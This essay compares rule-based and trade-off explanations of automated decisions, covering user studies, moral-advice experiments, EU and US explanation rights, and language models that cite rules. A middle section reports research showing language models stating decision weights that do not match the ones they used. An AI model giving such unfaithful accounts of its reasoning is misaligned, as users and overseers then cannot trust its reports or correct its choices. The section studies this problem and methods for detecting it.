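
The robot now takes the direct route, although the building has not changed. The two routes break even at a weight of $15 per collision, when both cost $34.

The original decision also has an accurate rule-based explanation: "The detour takes five minutes longer. If it took more than six minutes longer, the robot would use the direct route." The six-minute limit follows from the same figures, because the detour saves $8 in collisions and $4 in intrusion, which equals six minutes of delay at $2 each. A building manager could use the rule to predict what the robot will do if a closed corridor adds two minutes to the detour. But she couldn't learn from it that the robot treats one collision as equal to ten minutes of delay, which she might object to.

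### Insulin advice: rules against past cases

People with type 1 diabetes have to decide how much insulin to take before a meal, and the right dose depends on factors such as exercise and sleep. Van der Waa and colleagues invented a program that used such factors to recommend a higher or lower dose than usual. They ran two experiments, each with 45 people who imagined being patients. Most had no personal connection to diabetes. In each experiment, one group saw a contrastive rule with every recommendation. Another saw two similar past cases, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which the opposite had been right. The third group saw only the advice.

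One factor decided each of the program's recommendations, so there were no trade-offs to explain. The study therefore compared rules only with examples of past cases.

The first experiment tested whether people learned how the program worked. After 18 practice cases, participants saw 30 new cases, each with three facts about the patient. They predicted the program's advice and picked the fact that would decide it. The group that had seen rules was better at picking the deciding fact than either other group (p < 0.001). Even people without explanations picked it nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so many of the cases must have been fairly intuitive.

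The groups did not differ detectably in how well they predicted the advice itself (p = 0.264). This is surprising, because knowing which fact matters should help. Many participants said afterward that they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule existed. People who had seen rules felt more strongly that they understood the program than people who had seen no explanation. But across all participants, this feeling did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

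In the second experiment, the program gave wrong advice a third of the time because some of its thresholds were incorrect. For example, it took exercise into account only above 20 minutes, when the correct threshold was 17. Participants made 18 practice decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions while seeing the advice and any explanation. Rules should have been especially useful here. Someone who had seen the 20-minute threshold and learned that the advice was wrong for a patient planning 18 minutes of exercise could have worked out the program's mistake.

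People followed the advice more often when it was explained with past cases (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than when it had no explanation, but the number of right decisions did not differ detectably (p = 0.192). The result for rules is fragile because the analysis leaves out one member of the rules group, who followed the advice only a third of the time, and the researchers report that the exclusion affected the outcome.

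Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations seem to persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect. Their evidence is indirect but reasonable, because they counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right advice from wrong. If accuracy truly stayed the same, the extra compliance must have been split evenly between right and wrong advice, as it was for the invented loan officer. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

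### Robot routes: showing the rejected alternatives

Sukkerd and colleagues built a planner that explains its choice of route as a trade-off. It first finds the route with the lowest weighted total of time, collisions and intrusion. Then it searches for routes that reduce each of these in turn by at least a set amount, while worsening the others as little as possible according to their original weights.

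The planner considers only Pareto-optimal alternatives, which are routes that no other route can beat on one goal without doing worse on another. This rules out alternatives that nobody would want. The minimum improvement rules out routes that would teach the reader very little about the trade-off, such as one that saves two seconds. If no route does better on a goal, the reader is told that the chosen one is already the best possible for that goal.

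Finally, the planner fills in a template with what an alternative would improve and by how much, then what it would make worse. The sentence ends with the conclusion that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration.

In a test of these explanations, 99 people each received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. Each person then saw three maps, each with a route the robot had proposed, and judged whether it was the best available route at those prices. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different, randomly chosen prices in the other half. The 49 people in the control group saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusion. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with the trade-off explanation.

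The explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. The paper also describes this as being "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which overstates the effect. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and they can rise a lot when the chance of being right rises only moderately. Working back from the published regression gives these chances for a typical participant and question:

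| | Correct without explanation | Correct with trade-off explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot planned with the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Robot planned with different prices | 44% | 75% |

People with explanations were therefore about 1.3 times as likely to be right as people without them when the robot shared their prices, and 1.7 times as likely when it did not. These gains are still large, especially compared with the insulin study, where neither kind of explanation clearly improved decisions.

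Participants in both groups did worse when the robot's prices differed from theirs. Sukkerd and colleagues don't explain why, but one cause may be that people mostly accepted whatever the robot proposed. Without explanations, they accepted the route 68% of the time when it was the best one and 56% of the time when it wasn't. To reject a route, a person has to find a better one, and the control group had to find it on the map and estimate its time and risks unaided.

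The explanations supplied candidate routes, which would explain much of the improvement. But the best route at the participant's prices may sometimes have been missing, because the planner searches with its own weights. Participants were also about equally confident in both kinds of scenario, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to tell them when the robot's priorities differed from theirs.

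The task was easier than real life because participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, whereas few people know how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a collision. It is also unclear how much the trade-off sentence contributed, because no group received a plain table of alternative routes, which might have worked just as well.

### What a reader can check

Someone who receives a rule can check whether its condition holds. A loan applicant can compare her payslip with the threshold, and a patient can read a thermometer. The applicant can also test the rule against other cases, because one applicant with a lower income who got the loan would disprove a hard cut-off. She can do this without an opinion about how banks should lend, but she can't judge from the rule whether £30,000 is a sensible threshold.

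With a trade-off explanation, the reader can ask whether the weights are acceptable. A hospital manager might think $20 per collision is far too low for a building full of people on crutches, while an office manager might think it too high. Each can also work out whether their disagreement would change the route. In the example, anyone who puts the cost of a collision above $15 would choose the same route as the robot.

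The weights are harder to verify than a condition. Since any collision weight above $15 leads to the detour, an observer can't tell from a single trip whether the robot uses $16 or $200. *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes that options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which differences drove a choice. An observer needs to see many decisions, with different combinations of time, risk and intrusion, to estimate the weights.

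There is some evidence that people can make good use of weights when they are put into words. The method in *From Weights to Words* infers from a person's choices what matters to them, describes it in ordinary language and lets them edit the description. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and movie choices (449 people), people's edits made the model better at predicting new choices. However, they were correcting descriptions of their own preferences, and may be worse at judging a machine's.

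### A rule can hide a choice

The robot's decision to take the detour has more than one accurate rule. With the original weights, all of these are true:

- The detour takes five minutes longer. If it took more than six minutes longer, the robot would use the direct route.
- The detour avoids 0.4 expected collisions. If it avoided fewer than 0.3, the robot would use the direct route.
- The detour avoids four points of intrusion. If it avoided fewer than two, the robot would use the direct route.

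A company that wants its robot to seem careful would choose the second rule, and one that wants it to seem considerate would choose the third. Neither would be lying, but a reader who sees only one rule may conclude that the other factors didn't matter.

Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make this criticism of all explanations that highlight some features of a case and withhold others. They argue that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. They also list easily overlooked assumptions behind these explanations. One is that a recommended change corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the model stays the same, but the bank may have updated its program by the time an applicant earns the extra £200.

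Even a hard cut-off usually rests on an earlier trade-off. Somebody at the bank may have set it at £30,000 after comparing the cost of unpaid loans with the profit from lending to more customers. The refusal letter can describe the program's rule accurately and still leave out the most important decision, which was where to set the cut-off. The same can be true when moral advice appeals to a rule, or when a language model cites an access rule to refuse a request.

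### Weights can be made up afterward

The weights in Sukkerd's explanations are reliable because the planner used them to choose the route, and the template compares the routes the planner calculated. When a language model writes "I gave safety more weight than speed", nothing guarantees that it did, and a single decision will rarely contradict the claim.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such reports are in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five features, including ceiling height and floor area. The training data included the characters' choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

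The researchers then had the model make 50 new choices for each character and used them to estimate the weights it was actually using. They also asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature, in separate conversations where it could not see its choices.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights the model was using, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training. The trained model's answers therefore did reflect something it had learned, but they were far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74, even for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

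A model can also choose well and describe its choices badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same kind of task with Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested the largest one at two points in its training. At the earlier point, the weights behind its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By the later point, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Some smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the ones they used.

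These results are a reason to be cautious about trade-off explanations in prose. The early version of the model made sensible choices and could produce a neat list of numerical weights, so it would have passed a casual inspection. A user would have needed to statistically analyze dozens of its decisions to discover that the list was mostly wrong.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models. For 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful member, they measured how much each part of a small trained component contributed to making choices and to reporting weights. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the faithful models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. This comparison could eventually help detect made-up weights without reading the explanation. So far it has worked only in a narrow setting,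 with models researchers trained for the purpose.

### Comparing the forms directly

The insulin and robot studies can't show which form of explanation is better, because neither tested both forms and they used different tasks and measures. A limited literature search found no experiment that explained the same decision to one group with a rule and to another with a full trade-off, including the rejected alternatives, though three studies come close.

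In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted an imaginary machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, and their starting values came from Bayesian optimization, a method that searches for good settings by testing a few and estimating how the rest would perform. Participants cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one, with up to five tries at each egg. Depending on the group, the explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

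Participants succeeded with 54% of the eggs when given explanations, compared with 29% before. The format had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.47), trust or mental effort. But all three formats conveyed much the same content about which settings to leave alone and which to adjust, and the text was more or less the rules written out as sentences. The task also had only one goal, a soft yolk, so there was no trade-off to explain. The study is therefore good evidence that layout didn't matter much for this task, but provides little evidence about the difference between a rule and a trade-off.

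The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The eggs with explanations always came second, after people had practiced on the others, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit the effect of practice. The explanations also nearly gave away the answer. For an ostrich egg, the text recommended a starting temperature between 32 and 34 degrees on a slider from 0 to 35, and the right value was 34.

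Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) provide a better comparison in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained one AI to classify wines and another to classify mushrooms, each from six measurements. Some of their 340 participants learned about the AI from a decision tree, a branching series of rules with thresholds. Others saw a weight for each measurement, and a third group saw a mixture of both. Participants first had to predict the AI's answer for 40 items, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. In another 40 trials, they had to change one measurement to reverse the AI's answer.

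Neither form won overall. The clearest differences were these:

| Task | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI on mushrooms, explanation on screen | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting the AI on wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the AI's answer on wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules were easy to follow but hard to remember. People using the decision tree did much better with it on screen than without it, while people using weights did about equally well either way. Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study suggest that the tree was harder to remember because it requires the right measurement and the right threshold at every branch. One student realized that he had compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. With weights, many people ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction in which each measurement pushed the answer,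 which was often enough.

The last row of the table is unexpected, since a rule's main attraction is that it shows what would have to change. The likely reason is that the decision tree only approximated the AI. It agreed with the AI on 90% of the items that participants saw, but its thresholds were slightly different, so moving a measurement just past the tree's threshold often failed to change the AI's answer. Rawshan and colleagues found that people given rules made more cautious changes, probably because they were aiming at a threshold they remembered, which means a precise rule can be worse than a vague one if its thresholds are inaccurate.

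The study is a limited test of trade-off explanations. Participants saw weights but no rejected alternatives, and they were asked only what the AI would do, not whether the weights were acceptable. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who can read both kinds of explanation without much trouble.

Cau and Spano compared the two forms on a hypothetical decision with higher stakes. Their 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications. One group had no AI, and the others received advice from an AI that was right on five of the eight applications that counted. Depending on the group, the advice came with a rule, a chart of how much each factor had contributed, another kind of explanation, or no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

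The participants' comments are perhaps more informative. Twelve people found the rules useful and easy to understand, but another 12 found them hard to understand and complained that there was no reasoning behind them. Eight people said the chart of contributions was helpful and clear, while 10 wanted to know where the weights came from. Van der Waa's participants made the same complaint about the insulin rules.

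## Moral advice that follows rules or weighs outcomes

Moral advice allows a closer comparison of rules and trade-offs than the insulin and robot studies do, because moral philosophers justify choices in two ways that roughly match these forms. Deontological reasoning starts from duties and rights, and forbids some acts even when they would have good results. Utilitarian reasoning recommends whichever act has the best results overall, counting everyone's interests equally.

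Rule-based and outcome-based advice conflict in a dilemma called "Crying Baby". David is hiding from enemy soldiers in a basement with his baby and five other people. The baby starts to cry, and the soldiers will find and kill the others unless David smothers it. A deontological advisor tells him not to, because killing is wrong whatever it achieves. A utilitarian advisor tells him to do it, because one death is better than five.

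### The same advice from a person or a machine

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first two studies, participants read about either human experts or AI advisors. They gave their own answer to a dilemma, then saw an advisor's verdict with a one-sentence justification.

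Human and AI advisors used the same sentences. In dilemmas about killing, the deontological advisor said that the duty not to kill applies even when killing has good consequences. The utilitarian advisor appealed to the greater good and said that killing one person would have better consequences overall. The utilitarian explanation is a thin trade-off explanation because it includes no weights and leaves out what would be lost.

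People trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed the AI's advice. Participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

The effect of the type of advice depended on the dilemma. In some dilemmas, one person's death was a side effect of saving others, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a crowded room into a room with one person. In others, like Crying Baby, killing someone was the means of saving the others. The second study added dilemmas about helping strangers, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for charity or stay with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation.

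| Dilemmas | Participants who favored the utilitarian act | Participants who favored the other act | Advisor they trusted more | Advisor they trusted more, adjusted for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect | 70% | 18% | Utilitarian | Deontological |
| Killing as the means (first study) | 42% | 46% | Deontological | Deontological |
| Killing as the means (second study) | 45% | 47% | Deontological | Deontological |
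| Helping strangers or people close to you | 22% | 67% | Deontological | No clear difference |

Before any adjustment, people trusted the advisor whose verdict was more popular. But participants still trusted the deontological advisor more on killing as a means, where opinion was almost evenly split, so popularity probably isn't the whole explanation.

Myers and Everett then adjusted for how far each participant agreed with the advice. Agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the type of advice did. In the first study's dilemmas about killing as a means, the F statistics were 321 for agreement and 38 for type of advice, where a higher figure means a clearer effect. Participants still trusted deontological advisors slightly more in the dilemmas where someone had to die. They did not trust them significantly more in the dilemmas about helping strangers, but the published figures for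 that result are inconsistent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.861, which means no detectable effect, with an F statistic of 74, which would normally be highly significant.

With the same adjustment, endorsing a killing as a means to an end reduced trust in human advisors more than trust in AI advisors. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore usefully raise options that a person would avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

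### What people expect an AI to recommend

One reason for the smaller penalty may be that people already expect an AI to be utilitarian. Participants in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave deontological advice than when a human did. They also seemed to see good advice from an AI as partly luck. The more they agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree with that advisor again, but agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way.

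The last two studies tested these expectations without labeling the advisors. In the final one, 377 people read about James, whose office will blow up unless he kills a randomly chosen colleague. Four advisors judged this case and two variations of it. In the original, the killing would save five people. One variation replaced James with a woman called Julie, which should make no moral difference. The other raised the number saved to about 1,000, which might change whether the killing is justified.

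One advisor, a consistent utilitarian, always recommended the killing, and another always opposed it. A third changed its recommendation only when the number rose, and a fourth only when Julie replaced James. Participants trusted the advisor that always opposed the killing most and the fourth advisor least. When told that at least one advisor was an AI, 48.5% picked the consistent utilitarian as the most likely to be an AI, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

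Participants trusted the advisor who responded to the number of lives less than the one who always said no, even though they agreed with both about equally often. They may value predictability, and an advisor who follows a fixed rule is easier to predict. But the consistently utilitarian advisor was just as predictable as the one who always said no, and participants trusted it less, so predictability explains at most part of the difference.

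People may also think less of an argument when it sounds like the cold reasoning they expect from machines. Garcia and colleagues compared justifications written by people and by models, and found that raters tended to disagree with those that used cost-benefit language, such as talk of saving lives. They suggest that raters may have expected an AI to argue this way.

At least one developer trains its models in a way that doesn't fit the picture of AI as a strict utilitarian. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. These reasons are written for the model, so they don't show how users would respond to them as advice.

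### Less trusted, but still followed

Trust and reliance came apart in a larger study, which Everett also worked on. Claessens, Bocian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, tested 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They nevertheless moved their own moral judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. (Without agreed right answers, this can't be counted as overreliance.)

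In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found a similar pattern when people made a choice, read advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. Many switched when the advice opposed their first choice. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, those who had first made the utilitarian choice were especially likely to switch. AI and human advice had comparable effects.

The lower trust in AI may disappear when people have an actual conversation with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation decision with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Those who received advice rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, whereas the advisors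 in Myers and Everett's studies offered a single sentence. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, so the AI gained more trust without visibly affecting behavior, the reverse of what happened in the 12 countries.

### Rule-followers are not always trusted more

Researchers also dispute whether people trust rule-followers more. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) argued that earlier researchers had used too narrow a set of dilemmas. They varied five features of the dilemmas, including whether the harm was fatal and whether it came from action or inaction. These features affected trust somewhat, but participants' own moral preferences affected it much more. Deontologists and utilitarians each favored people who shared their approach.

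This is less of a contradiction than the title suggests. Myers and Everett also found that agreement mattered more than the type of advice, and the remaining dispute is over a small advantage that persists after adjusting for agreement. Because they measured agreement imprecisely, with one seven-point question, the adjustment misses some of its effect, and the true advantage could be smaller than they estimated.

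Zhang and Zhao studied a bot's tone and the type of moral advice it gave, in an experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 Chinese participants first chatted with the bot about personal stress for about six minutes. The bot was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. It then gave utilitarian or deontological advice on a dilemma in which the harm was either minor or a matter of life and death.

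Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people than when it refused. Zhang suggests they may have read that choice as concern for the people it would save. Tone alone made little difference. Participants found the warm bot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In life-or-death cases, they thought the formal bot was more capable of moral judgment and feeling, particularly when its advice was utilitarian.

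The result suggests that weighing outcomes does not always make an advisor seem cold. It is weaker evidence about trust, because people may think an advisor has moral emotions and still not trust it. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated.

### The verdict changes with the reason

A more basic problem with all these comparisons of deontological and utilitarian advice is that the advisors differ in what they recommend as well as why. In Crying Baby, the deontological advisor opposes smothering the baby and the utilitarian advisor recommends it. A participant who distrusts the utilitarian may dislike weighing outcomes, or may dislike anyone who recommends smothering a baby. The second explanation is hard to dismiss after the last of Myers and Everett's studies. The summary that participants rated there listed only what each advisor had recommended, without reasons,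 and they still placed the most trust in the advisor who consistently opposed killing.

Adjusting for agreement doesn't remove the problem, because someone may agree that David should smother the baby and still be wary of an advisor who readily says so. The verdicts also differ in whether they call for action. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants' moral trust averaged 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 7 for advisors who recommended action and 3.8 for those who recommended inaction. If people generally prefer advice to act, that preference would help utilitarian advisors in sacrifice dilemmas and could partly hide any dislike of their reasons.

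To separate the reason from the verdict, a researcher has to pair each verdict with both kinds of reason. This is easier with everyday dilemmas. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used one about a person who has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. The advice and trust scores below are invented, with trust measured from 1 to 7:

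| | Keep the promise | Sell online |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "You gave your word, and a better offer doesn't release you from it." (5.0) | "The laptop is yours until you hand it over, so you may sell it to anyone." (4.0) |
| Outcomes | "Your uncle's trust is worth more to you than $100." (4.9) | "The extra $100 will help you more than it costs your uncle." (3.9) |

The usual experiment compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one and finds a large advantage for the rule-follower:

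5.0 − 3.9 = 1.1 points

With all four cells, the researcher can calculate the effect of the reason while holding the verdict fixed:

[(5.0 − 4.9) + (4.0 − 3.9)] ÷ 2 = 0.1 points

And the effect of the verdict while holding the kind of reason fixed:

[(5.0 − 4.0) + (4.9 − 3.9)] ÷ 2 = 1.0 point

In this example, nearly all the apparent advantage comes from what the advisor recommended. Real results could show the opposite, or show that the kind of reason matters for only one of the verdicts.

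The researcher would also need to match the reasons in length and check that they are equally convincing, since comparing a weak argument from rules with a strong argument from outcomes would only test the quality of the arguments. Several dilemmas would be better than one, and participants should answer before and after the advice, so that the experiment measures reliance as well as trust. A fifth and sixth group could each receive one of the two verdicts without a reason.

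Some combinations will sound forced, since it is hard to write a natural rule that tells David to smother his child. But ordinary advice often mixes rules and outcomes. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, the GPT-4o advice to keep the promise included both praise for reliability and a claim that the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the money.

### Advice with and without reasons

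Two teams have kept the advisor's verdict the same and varied whether the advisor gave a reason for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read a dilemma about sacrificing someone, along with a recommendation that came either alone or with a short ethical justification. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT for some participants and to a human moral advisor for others.

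People accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whichever source they believed it came from. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may like advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who mainly wants to stop deliberating has little use for reasons. This could also explain why people follow an advisor they say they trust less.

Landes and colleagues found much the same with the laptop and another everyday dilemma. Their 663 participants gave an initial answer, chatted with a bot called AdviceAI, and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group saw reasonable arguments for the recommendation. Another saw only the recommendation, padded to a similar length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third saw absurd arguments, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

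On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. With good reasons, it moved them about 10 points, as calculated from the published averages. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a true gap of three points, so good reasons may have made the recommendation slightly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and stop deferring when they notice something clearly wrong with it.

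In a separate experiment with 490 people, the bot, AdviceAI, first gave either useful answers or nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated the nonsensical version much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as the useful version's did.

These results don't show that rules and outcomes are equally persuasive. Even if an acceptable reason adds nothing, one that the reader objects to can be worse than no reason at all, as with the sentient laptops. A participant who finds it repellent to weigh one life against five might resist a verdict she would have accepted without the explanation.

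Reasons also affected what people said about the advice more than the answers they gave. In the 663-person experiment, participants who saw good reasons rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy than those who saw none, and were more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers did not move detectably further.

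## Explaining a refusal: a credit score in court and models that cite rules

Participants in the moral advice experiments could ignore the advice without consequences. Someone whose application fails has to live with the decision, so she needs reasons she can use, either to contest the refusal or to work out what to change so she can apply again successfully. Researchers call the second option recourse. An explanation that helps with one of these can be useless for the other.

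### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees this information to people subject to fully automated decisions. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

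The company had told CK a score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then sued to have it enforced, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a company in this position has to disclose. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

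CK would have learned very little from "equal weighting", even if it was accurate. Suppose a company rates four facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and requires an average of at least 60. A customer with ratings of 90, 80, 20 and 30 averages 55 and fails. The four facts counted equally, but they also counted equally for everyone who passed.

More seriously, the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent CK showed very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Vienna court took this as a clear sign that the information was wrong.

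That court's expert thought CK should receive the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that are assigned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers.

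### "Actually applied", and intelligible

The CJEU took a different approach from the expert, holding that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court reasoned that people need to understand why an automated decision was made to properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. Most people can't work through a scoring formula, and in a full list of steps they may miss the one that went against them.

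In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court says that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The customer with the average of 55 could learn, for example, that she would have passed if her address had earned 40 points instead of 20. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law center CDBF, considers this a good method.

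The standard therefore has two parts. The explanation must be faithful to what was "actually applied", so a sensible account of how credit scores usually work isn't enough. It must also be intelligible to the customer, which is different from being plausible. Like the loan applicant who was refused over £200, a customer may understand the reason and find it absurd, and is then well placed to contest the decision.

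The two parts are hard to combine when a score has many factors. A company that uses hundreds of factors has to leave most of them out to be concise, so it can pick the least embarrassing of several accurate statements, as with the robot's detour. The same customer would also have passed if her fourth rating had been 50 instead of 30. If that rating came from her age, the company could mention only her address and still be truthful.

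Such a statement may also point to nothing she can change. If CK had learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have had strong grounds for a complaint but no way to improve her next application. The ruling is about contesting decisions, so an explanation can satisfy it without showing applicants how to get a different result.

### Who checks the explanation?

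CK could see that something was wrong because her score contradicted the refusal, but most customers have no such clue. The Vienna court worried that if people couldn't verify what they were told, companies could give them incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

The CJEU's answer on trade secrets may help with this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's, deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

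An authority with the formula could compare it with the explanation the customer received, but customers depend on the authority to do this. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an analysis on a consumer law blog, points out that the ruling gives them no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

### Principal reasons in the United States

US law has a simpler requirement. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies credit must give the principal reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) notes that, according to the official guidance, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

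A short list such as "high debt, short credit history" is easy to read and easy for lenders to standardize, but it doesn't show how much lower the debt would have to be or whether paying it off would be enough alone. The CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data would show how much lower and, if the company words it carefully, whether that would be enough.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

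The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions that an organization bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right in CK's case applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply when an employee makes the final decision using an AI system's output.

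Article 86 should already apply, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 covers provisions without a date of their own, and Article 86 has none. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), confirms that this date still stands. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, left the article unchanged.

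But the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that credit assessment is among the affected uses. Until then, a bank could argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk, so Article 86 gives the applicant no right to an explanation. The applicant could reply that the article only requires the system to be listed in Annex III, and it is. The bank seems to have the better argument, since the article requires a high-risk system and the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply yet.

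The amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private credit-scoring system that stays unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 even after 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates.

### Right reason, wrong advice

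The legal standards concern what an organization discloses. Arunkumar V tested whether acting on the disclosure would work when fixed rules make the decision and a language model writes the explanation.

One of the cases concerns public housing in the US. A family's application breaks two federal rules, one against net assets over $100,000 and another against owning a home suitable to live in. Either is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, was given both rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation.

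| | Assets over $100,000 | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| After following the explanation | No | Yes | Refused |
| If the family gave up only the home | Yes | No | Refused |
| If the family fixed both | No | No | Eligible |

The explanation was true, but the family would naturally take it to mean that they would qualify once their assets were below the limit. They could spend months getting there and receive a second refusal for a reason that already applied the first time. (In reality, selling the home could also push their assets back over the limit. The study ignores such links and lets each fact change independently.)

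In a weighted score, a strong factor can make up for a weak one, so the customer with the average of 55 could pass by improving either of her low ratings. When each reason is a separate requirement, doing well on one can't make up for failing another, so a short list of principal reasons is riskier.

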